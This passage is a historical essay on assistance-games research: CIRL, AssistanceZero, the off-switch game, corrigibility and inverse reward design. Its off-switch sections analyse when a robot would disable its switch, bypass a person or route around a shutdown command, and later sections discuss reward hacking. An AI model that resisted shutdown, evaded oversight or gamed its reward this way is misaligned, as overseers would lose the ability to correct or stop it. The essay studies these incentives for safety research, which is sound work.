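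These figures assume that the two players share a convention, and more than one convention can work. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue button and a red one. Pressing the blue button would naturally mean a request for the blue object, but if both players expect it to mean the red object, neither has a reason to change. People tend to settle on the obvious meaning, but the theory does not yet explain how a robot would.

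Malik and colleagues (2018) addressed the rapid growth in the number of rules. Their planner evaluates one robot plan at a time. Because the human knows $\theta$ and can anticipate how the robot will respond, the planner can calculate the human's best action directly and ignore all the other rules. With three recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than a fifth of a second.

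Faster planning also made it possible to see how a person teaches the robot through her actions. In the game with soup and sandwiches, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would be a waste if she were alone, but here the robot can infer that she does not want soup because she did not reach for the tomatoes. Malik and colleagues presented this as work on value alignment and cited Bostrom in their first paragraph, although the advance is a planning algorithm.

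In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues dropped the robot and presented assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. They argued that RLHF can reward a system for fooling the people who judge it. An assistance game removes that incentive because the reward depends on what the person actually wants. The paper's impact statement cites Russell's argument that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

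They tested the idea in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier studies. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and reduced its reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. One part of its neural network predicts the plan, another predicts the human's next action, and a search over possible futures uses both predictions to choose the assistant's next action. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

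Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. The assistant learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player broke one or two misplaced ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game, so the claim that assistance games are better than RLHF rests on argument rather than experiment.

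A failed variant shows why the human and the assistant share a reward. To give the standard algorithm a clearer signal, researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero also lacks much of what was new in 2016. Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a model of the human, based on recordings of five people and some planning, and then train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. This makes the human part of the environment again, as in the Oregon State model. Some of the recordings show people working with a helper, so the model may pick up any teaching they did, but the method does not solve for the best way to teach. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both Fern's group and the Berkeley paper with introducing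 assistance games, and count Javdani's joystick work as an early example.

Two papers from July 2026 go in different directions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac at Princeton, returns to the robot and shows how ordinary IRL can leave a person powerless. A person and a robot are stacking blocks into one of two shapes. For shape A the next block has to go at the side, while for shape B it can go at the side or on top. Let $b$ be the robot's initial belief in A. If a perfectly rational person puts a block at the side, the IRL robot's belief in A rises to

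$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. A robot that starts out 25% confident that the person wants shape A reaches only 40%, so it finishes shape B. It also finishes B if she puts her block on top instead, so she cannot get A either way. A robot that expects to be taught would conclude from the first placement that she wants A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top.

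Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning solves games like this one. They list human-robot interaction first among their keywords, yet they also claim that long-term safety requires letting the person redirect the robot. They acknowledge that other alignment researchers doubt it is wise to read a lesson into the actions of someone who may not be teaching. They answer that such a robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is wrong.

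*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) moved the research into learning theory. The game repeats many times, the person's goal may change from round to round, and the two players have to develop a common language as they play. Over the long run, the paper's algorithms earn at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best possible pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to run her half of the algorithm, so the difficulty that the 2016 paper conceded remains. Russell is a coauthor, but the paper mentions misaligned AI only in its review of earlier work, so a reader who didn't know his history would classify it as theory.

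### Would somebody else have written it?

The answer depends on which part of the paper an equivalent result would have to match. Roboticists and psychologists were already close to a game in which the person teaches. Fisac and colleagues built into their robot an account of teaching from a 2014 paper by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths, in which a teacher and a learner each reason about the other. A speed-up of a few years still seems the best guess for this part of the result.

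A separate claim is that the game defines what AI should aim for. Hadfield-Menell described the field's habit of starting with a given objective as a fault in the theory, and CIRL as an attempt to fix it. Roboticists and psychologists had not set out to do that, perhaps because, as he remarked, laboratory work had not required a formal theory. Quanta reported that Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thought Russell's team had greatly clarified the problem by specifying the behaviour to aim at. If that clarification is CIRL's result, no rival work was close to it in 2016, and the safety motive deserves most of the credit.

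Its practical value is harder to judge. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current methods cannot track uncertainty well enough for systems advanced enough to be a threat. He regarded the games mainly as an analytical tool for working out which research to do next.

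## The off-switch game

Later in 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an assistance game to analyse whether a robot should leave a person able to switch it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The off-switch game shows when a machine that works for a person's benefit, but is unsure what benefits her, has a reason to leave the switch alone.

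### Three moves

The robot has one action in mind, which is worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch
- tell her what it proposes and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

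Both players get the same payoff:

| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

It may seem odd that the robot decides whether the switch works. Hadfield-Menell explained to AXRP that the game measures the incentive to accept oversight, so it has to include an option with no oversight. The incentive is

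$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$. The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the best the robot can do alone, which is to act if the action is good on average and switch itself off if it isn't.

A rational human allows the action if it is good for her and presses the switch if it is bad, so $\Delta$ is never negative. If the action is good, waiting gives the same result as acting and a better result than switching off. If the action is bad, waiting and switching off both give 0, while acting gives a loss. Waiting is never worse than either alternative in any case, so it cannot be worse on average. If the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, waiting is strictly better on average than either alternative, even if the robot is 99% sure.

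Suppose a kitchen robot is about to pour away a jar of cloudy liquid. With probability 0.8 the liquid has spoiled, and discarding it is worth 10. With probability 0.2 it is the owner's sourdough starter, and discarding it is worth −20. Acting at once yields $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. Waiting for the owner yields $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, because she lets the robot discard spoiled liquid but stops it from discarding the starter. So $\Delta$ is $8 - 4 = 4$, the expected loss she prevents.

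Now suppose she gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, whatever is in the jar. Waiting yields

$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e$$

This is better than 4 only while $e$ is below 1/3. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% confident that the liquid has gone off, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields $9.9 - 10.1e$, so an error rate of 2% is enough to make waiting worse. A robot that is completely certain will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. In his 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Hadfield-Menell said that a system that is open to oversight at first should be expected to lose its incentive to remain so as it learns.

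Her decision is useful to the robot only because it depends on what is in the jar. If she allowed the action half the time regardless of the contents, waiting would yield 2 on average, and the robot would do better to act without waiting.

### Deference and usefulness

Most of the paper's analysis replaces the two possible values with a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive is then

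$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to $U$.

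For a normal belief with the jar's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 12, and a rational human, the first term is 4.53 and the second is 1.48, so $\Delta$ is 3.05. Halving the standard deviation cuts $\Delta$ to 0.91.

The formula also covers a noisily rational human. If she is noisy enough and the robot is sure enough, $\Delta$ becomes negative. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler doesn't know, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

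Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain a robot should be by simulating a designer who builds one for unknown customers. The robot gets a noisy reading of what its customer wants, and the designer can program it to treat the reading as noisier than it is. This gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but also leads it to make less use of its information about the customer. Average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. The more actions the robot could choose from, the more value the designer lost by making it defer.

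In 2018, Hadfield-Menell gave Clippy as an example of excessive deference. Clippy was the paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept offering help and always went away when told to. He thought this kind of failure was mild compared with an existential risk, but he expected companies to avoid it because people don't buy assistants that pester them.

### A question from the safety community

"The Off-Switch Game" states its purpose more plainly than the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper does. Its introduction quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments", then discusses Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation will be a subgoal of most goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that, at the extreme, the two players could represent "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems".

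The closest predecessor was "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI) and three colleagues. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite incentives to resist. Soares and his colleagues looked for a way to add this property to a given utility function without changing the system's other behaviour. Their best result was a system that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

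The off-switch game improves on indifference by adding a person whose choices give the robot information. If a random event replaces her, the robot never gains by waiting, which resembles the earlier result. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the two models differ mainly in what they let the machine believe, since the system in the 2015 model cannot learn anything more about its utility.

He also gave AXRP two reasons for writing the paper. One was to translate some of the ideas in "Corrigibility" into an assistance game. The other was to answer the AI researchers who heard Russell's talks on existential risk and kept replying that people could just turn the machine off. The paper was meant to show them why a machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent this. Asked whether it had worked, he said "not really", because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other subjects.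 He recommended a long blog post by Rodney Brooks, one of the world's best-known roboticists, for the other side of the argument.

In 2018 he described the paper as "a simple model of an existential risk setting". The published paper gives the same motive, so hindsight is a much smaller problem here than for the cooperative paper.

The paper's methods give no sign of a safety motivation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the central theorem "exactly analogous" to an old result in decision theory, that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision because the person deciding can always ignore it. The formula for normally distributed beliefs follows from a standard identity for the normal distribution. The shared objective had already appeared in Fern's work on assistants, which the paper cites. The acknowledged funders included a self-driving research centre and the National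 Science Foundation as well as safety donors.

### Did roboticists need an answer?

Roboticists had long built machines with emergency stops. An industrial arm has no model of its stop button and cannot plan around it, so engineers had no practical reason to ask whether the arm would interfere with the button. They could make the stop reliable by ensuring that the controller could not override it. An incentive to disable the off switch becomes a problem only when a machine can take the switch into account in its plans.

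They did have a reason to ask a nearby question, which is when a machine should follow a person's command. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They list several precedents:

- Warren Teitelman's "Do What I Mean" software of 1970 corrected programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended.
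- Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni in 1994, and Matthias Scheutz and Charles Crowell in 2007, suggested that an autonomous system should sometimes disobey. Scheutz and Crowell presented their paper at an ethics workshop of a robotics conference.
- Dragan and Srinivasa in 2012 combined a user's steering with the robot's prediction of where the user wanted to go.

The joystick work comes close to a theory of override, since the user can keep pushing back against the machine. But no system on the list lets the machine choose whether the person can still override it, so none could show what would make a machine preserve that ability.

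The off-switch paper's literature review cites no robotics research on interruption. The closest work it cites, besides "Corrigibility", is a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on letting people interrupt a learning system without distorting what it learns. Armstrong also co-authored "Corrigibility". A gap in a literature review is weak evidence, because authors can miss things and benefit from looking original. An oversight seems less likely here, however, because Dragan co-authored both Berkeley papers and had written some of the closest robotics research.

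*When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, later cited Milli and colleagues alongside research on how far people trust automation.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The first challenge came from the same group in 2017, when Milli and colleagues extended the game to many rounds. In each round the human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot uses her orders to estimate what she wants before it decides whether to obey. Milli and colleagues proved that if she is not perfectly rational, a robot that correctly infers her preferences gets more reward than one that always obeys. The robot that infers her preferences also becomes less obedient over time, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

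AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan was nervous about a robot that calculates whether to defer, because the calculation might be wrong. Milli and colleagues had studied that possibility in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that might matter to the human. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model lacked features that mattered, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a kitchen robot with no concept of allergies might treat an order to leave out the peanuts as a mistake.

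Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot obey for a trial period, such as the first ten orders, while it checks whether its model can explain each order on its own. If the model often fails, the robot should keep obeying. They also recommended that the robot use the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of preferences that makes the observed orders most probable. A robot that uses this estimate follows the first order whenever any robot of this type would, and misjudging how rational the person is does not change its choices.

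In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that these safeguards still assumed too much. He asked what happens if a programmer makes an error in the reward function. In his game, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of games, the robot has a sign error and computes +54 where the true value is −50, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Carey's research, and Soares gave feedback on drafts.

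The disaster happens in 5% of games, but it lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from the rest. The faulty robot has no reason to follow a shutdown command, so adding one doesn't help unless the robot is programmed to obey it without any calculation. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the command never reaches it, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

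Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a sound robot shut itself down when nobody wanted it to. A reward that exactly compensated the robot for shutting down worked if avoiding the button carried a slight disadvantage, but failed if avoiding it brought even a small benefit. He objected to the trial period on similar grounds, since a robot that cannot tell two actions apart might predict the human's orders perfectly and then always carry out the worse of the two.

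None of this refutes the theorem, which assumes that the robot's belief is correct. Carey argued that people want an off switch for when something has gone wrong, so a guarantee that requires everything else to be right is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and thought it quite feasible to describe one within the cooperative game.

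Hadfield-Menell's position was fairly close to this. He said in 2018 that people want to be able to turn systems off because they don't expect to explain everything they care about. In 2021 he told the AXRP podcast that some settings might call for a strict off switch, and that it is probably a mistake to build systems that tend towards perfectly rational behaviour. It is still disputed whether a designer can make the robot's uncertainty broad enough to include the designer's own errors. Carey's example gives a good reason to doubt it, since the robot has no uncertainty about the part of its program that contains the error. The block-stacking robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* was impossible to redirect even without a programming error.

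*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result concerns a machine that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build reliably. The paper therefore proposes a method that would make a system with any goal accept correction.

### Other beliefs, other humans

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues objected to the assumptions that the human is noisily rational and the robot's belief is normally distributed, which they considered unnatural in many cases. They replaced the human who errs with a rational one who sometimes has the opposite preferences, which let them use standard game theory. They worked at Linköping University and the Australian National University, and presented the paper as research on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

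Their result depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The expression $8 - 12e$ for the jar is an instance of it. (The printed theorem uses the probability that the human is right about a bad action, but the proof correctly uses the probability that she is wrong.) The result makes the model more general without changing its lesson. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes, by a different argument, that a robot never bypasses a fully rational human and must be uncertain if it is to defer to one who makes mistakes.

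*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) questions the decision theory. An AI system might not value learning, so the argument from free information might not apply to it. Even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. Both points are compatible with the original paper, which assumed a robot that maximises expected value and had already shown that human error can remove the incentive. Neth published the article in a philosophy journal and thanked an audience at a CHAI workshop, so the centre was discussing its critics' arguments with them.

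The hardest criticism to answer came from CHAI itself. In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that people worry most about machines that know more than they do. A footnote in the 2016 paper mentioned that the two players may have different information, but the model did not include this.

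Their example is an assistant that helps a person delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
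| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. Her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question concerns modern code, and the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So the best assistant for a perfectly rational person sometimes acts without asking her.

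Giving her more information can reduce her control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she can see the full number, its best policy is to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she no longer decides whether the second type runs.

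In the example, the assistant does bypass her for her own good, and both players would choose this policy in advance. But a person watching code run without her permission cannot tell a perfect assistant from a faulty one. Communication is a better answer, since Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is again an optimal policy if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. A more limited channel, however, can make the assistant defer less than it would with no communication. They also assume that asking doesn't reduce the players' payoff. If a robot is nearly sure of the answer, even a small reduction would outweigh the benefit of asking.

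Some later researchers have stopped relying on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the game with private information and designs a small set of reward functions to guarantee corrigibility in it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, but gives the shutdown command a value that doesn't depend on the task, much like the emergency stop that roboticists started with.

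### How long the result would have waited

By a loose standard, a robot that asks before it acts whenever the answer is worth having counts as an equivalent result. Engineers trying to build better assistants would probably have reached this within a few years. Fern's group had already suggested that an assistant could look ahead to decide whether to ask a question, and the theorem on free information was available to everyone.

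A stricter standard requires an explanation of why a machine might leave its own off switch alone. The other people known to be working on this question in 2015 and 2016, Soares's group and Orseau and Armstrong, were studying how to keep control of AI systems. Most of the identifiable critics belonged to the same community or were in conversation with it. Brooks, the roboticist in the debate, argued against the paper. This is good evidence that finding such an explanation depended on a safety motive, and the robotics literature offers no basis for estimating when someone would have found it without one.

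The off-switch result depended much less on the Berkeley group. Hadfield-Menell called the point a "relatively clear observation about incentives", and the proof takes a few lines once the game is set up. Soares and his colleagues had already posed the problem, and Wängberg's group produced a more general analysis within a year of the original. If Russell and his students had worked on something else, another safety researcher might well have found the result a year or two later.

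## Inverse reward design

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to defer when it is uncertain about what people want, but it doesn't specify what the robot should be uncertain about. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an answer for robots that work from a written reward function. The robot should treat this function, the "proxy reward", as evidence of what the designer intended, and interpret it in light of the setting she wrote it for.

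*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that followed it literally might drive straight in. But the robot has information about where Alice tested it. There was no lava there, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour, and Alice could equally have meant that one.

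On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell gave a commercial version of the story. A company that makes household robots fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and pays roboticists to adjust the reward function until the robot behaves well in all of them. The resulting reward function is good evidence of what the company wants in rooms like those, but poor evidence of what it wants when the robot encounters something the warehouse lacked.

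### From the written reward to the intended one

The model describes a path by its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and multiplies each feature by a weight. Alice has intended weights $w^*$ in mind and writes down proxy weights $\tilde{w}$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she does this well but not perfectly. A proxy is exponentially more probable the better the behaviour it produces in training, as judged by the intended reward:

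$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment, and $\tilde{\phi}$ gives the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces there. $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. This is the noisily rational formula again, except that the person's "action" is now writing a reward function. The proxy weights need not resemble the intended ones, because only the resulting behaviour counts.

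Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some candidate $w$ is what Alice intended:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

The normalising constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. Without it, the robot would favour candidates that score everything highly. For example, a candidate that gave every path an extra 100 points would look far more probable, even though it would rank the paths the same way. Dividing by $\tilde{Z}(w)$ cancels the extra points.

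The constant also makes the calculation intractable, because Alice could have written infinitely many reward functions, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first sums over only a random sample of reward functions and plans for each of those. The second sums instead over the paths the robot could take, which reduces the problem to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward function, then infers her intentions as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of that behaviour. $\beta$ is larger when the robot assumes Alice is more skilled.

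### A short route across lava

Suppose Alice has only two reward functions to choose from. In training, one keeps the robot on the path and the other sends it across the grass. If she dislikes grass, keeping to the path is worth 7 to her and crossing the grass is worth 5. If she doesn't mind grass, the values are the other way round, because the grass is quicker. With $\beta = 1$, an Alice who dislikes grass writes the first function with probability

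$$\frac{e^7}{e^7 + e^5} = 0.88$$

while an Alice who doesn't mind grass writes it with probability 0.12. A robot that receives the first function should therefore multiply the odds that she dislikes grass by about 7.

The robot now considers two possible intended rewards that both penalise grass and differ only on lava. One treats lava as no worse than dirt, while the other subtracts an extra 20 for each square of lava. Training contains no lava, so under both rewards the path is worth 7, the grass is worth 5, and Alice's choice has probability 0.88. Because the probabilities are equal, a robot that was 10% sure that lava is harmful before it saw her reward function is still 10% sure afterwards.

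On a new map, reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps, one of them across lava, and a long route takes eight steps on dirt.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Lava harmless (90%) | 6 | 2 |
| Lava harmful (10%) | −14 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |
| Worst case | −14 | 2 |

A robot that plans for the average reward across its candidate reward functions drives through the lava. It would take the long route only if it had initially assigned more than a 20% probability to lava being harmful, and nothing in training could have changed that probability. Planning for the average is the same as planning with a single averaged reward function, so it ignores how uncertain the robot is. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route regardless of the probabilities, as long as at least one of its candidate reward functions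 treats lava as harmful.

Hadfield-Menell conceded on the AXRP podcast that the first robot could be right, since the strange terrain might be a magic carpet that leads straight to the gold. He defended worst-case planning as a convenient way to account for the fact that some failures are catastrophic without specifying exactly how likely they are.

His first attempt at it "totally failed", and it took him a long time to see why. A reward function can be inferred from behaviour only up to an added constant, so the robot's candidates include arbitrary constants. In the table, adding 30 to both scores in the "harmful" row gives 16 and 32. This doesn't change Alice's preferences, but the worst case is now 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so the robot takes the short route and drives into the lava.

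The remedy is to pick a reference point and require every candidate reward function to give it the same score. That choice also determines what the robot does when it is unsure. If the reference is the starting position, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference is the average behaviour from training, the robot tries to do something similar on the new map. This second option worked best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments. Someone has to choose the fallback, because the robot can't infer it from Alice's reward function.

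### Lavaland

The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also included 5% lava. The outcome measured was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. One robot took the proxy reward literally. The others used one of the approximations to infer a range of intended rewards, then planned for the worst case.

In the easier versions, the robot had an indicator for every type of terrain. One version added lava that Alice had forgotten. Another modelled reward hacking, in which a machine scores well in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward function literally could mistake nearby lava for the target. The robot that used inverse reward design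 (IRD) inferred that either sensor could explain Alice's reward function, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

In the harder versions, the robot observed 50 noisy numbers for each square instead of the indicators. The typical values of these numbers depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to assign rewards of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version, she took 1,000 examples of these terrains and fitted a linear function from the raw numbers to the rewards. In the other, she trained a classifier to label every square as target, dirt or grass, and attached the rewards to the labels.

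The IRD robot touched lava less often than the literal robot in the easier versions, and it did about as well with the raw numbers. With the classifier, every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to give lava some label, and a single square labelled "target" was enough to attract the robot. The IRD robot did worse because it reasoned about training maps that the classifier had already labelled. It had to find a linear reward function that matched the behaviour on those maps and also recover the uncertainty that the labels hid.

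Lavaland shows that the idea can work, but it was a favourable test. The simulated designer made the kind of mistake the model was built to handle, and the researchers chose their planning method after comparing several on the two easier tasks. The scoring also did not penalise excessive caution, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged several limits. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer would work better. Repeated planning makes inference slow in complex environments. They also assumed linear reward functions, and IRD can't recover an intention if no candidate reward function comes close to it. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no linear function of the three would express what Alice wants.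 The kitchen robot with no concept of allergies has the same weakness. Their model also treats a designer's mistakes as independent accidents, and they had not yet studied systematic errors or real designers.

### Two ancestries

Much of IRD's theory came from outside AI safety. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto defined the reward design problem in their 2010 paper "Where Do Rewards Come From?". They observed that when a designer chooses a reward function for an agent of limited ability, the best choice may differ from the designer's real measure of success. For instance, an agent that can't plan far ahead may do better if it is rewarded for each step along the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopted this definition but moved the limitation from the agent to the designer, and the "inverse" in their title refers to inverting this problem.

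IRD also drew on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists reproduce this inference with models in which a speaker chooses words with a literal listener in mind. In IRD, Alice is the speaker, and the literal listener is the robot she imagines as she writes the reward function.

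The IRL approximation uses a method that Brian Ziebart and three colleagues published in 2008. One of the colleagues, Andrew Bagnell, later co-authored the joystick paper with Javdani.

The description of the problem came from AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discussed "negative side effects" and "reward hacking" as ways a badly specified reward can fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took both terms and built a version of Lavaland around each. But people had noticed such failures well before 2016. One example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more, comes from Russell's AI textbook. Russell was also a founder of IRL, so he is part of the history of both fields.

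### Back to the robot arm

In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, two of the five IRD authors, worked with Ratner to turn the idea into a tool that would save roboticists time. A reward function has to work in many environments, and a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* presents a method that lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment. The method treats each function as evidence of a single intended reward and multiplies the IRD likelihoods together.

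They tested it with people recruited online, who moved sliders to set the weights until the robot's path matched one they had been shown. Thirty people did this for five grid maps, and 60 did it for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Writing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

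In follow-up tests on grid maps, the average gains were smaller, at 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. With two terrains, or with all five, it did about as well as the usual approach. It saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

These studies also provided some evidence about IRD, this time with real people as the designers. Participants wrote a reward function for all the grid maps at once, and regret fell when Ratner and colleagues treated that function as evidence instead of following it literally. Still, the participants were copying a path that somebody else had chosen, which is easier than deciding what they wanted.

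The paper's stated purpose is to make reward design "faster, easier, and more reliable", with self-driving cars as a future use. It cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only for the point that reward functions are hard to write down. Its robot plans for the average reward, so the robotics version kept the inference that helps engineers but left out the worst-case planning that had kept the Lavaland robot away from lava.

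### Asking about red-eye flights

Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid what it doesn't understand, though asking a question might resolve the uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the right flight in training, a $7 nonstop. Since it never chose an overnight flight by mistake, she forgets to penalise them, and it buys one the next time.

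Plain IRD can infer only that the $7 flight was the best available, which reveals nothing about overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the assistant offer Alice two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is ideal, but her choice of the second function shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. The assistant asks the questions it expects to learn most from. Offering only a few options per question also makes the normalising constant manageable, because it covers only the answers Alice could have given.

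In simulations, asking as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than plain IRD, and well-chosen questions did better still. The simulated designers answered using the formula the method assumes, so the method would probably work less well with real people. Hadfield-Menell co-authored this paper too, but its introduction presents reward design as a central issue in AI safety and alignment. Two lines of work from the 2017 paper therefore had different stated purposes in the same year, robotics and safety.

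### Proxy rewards since 2025

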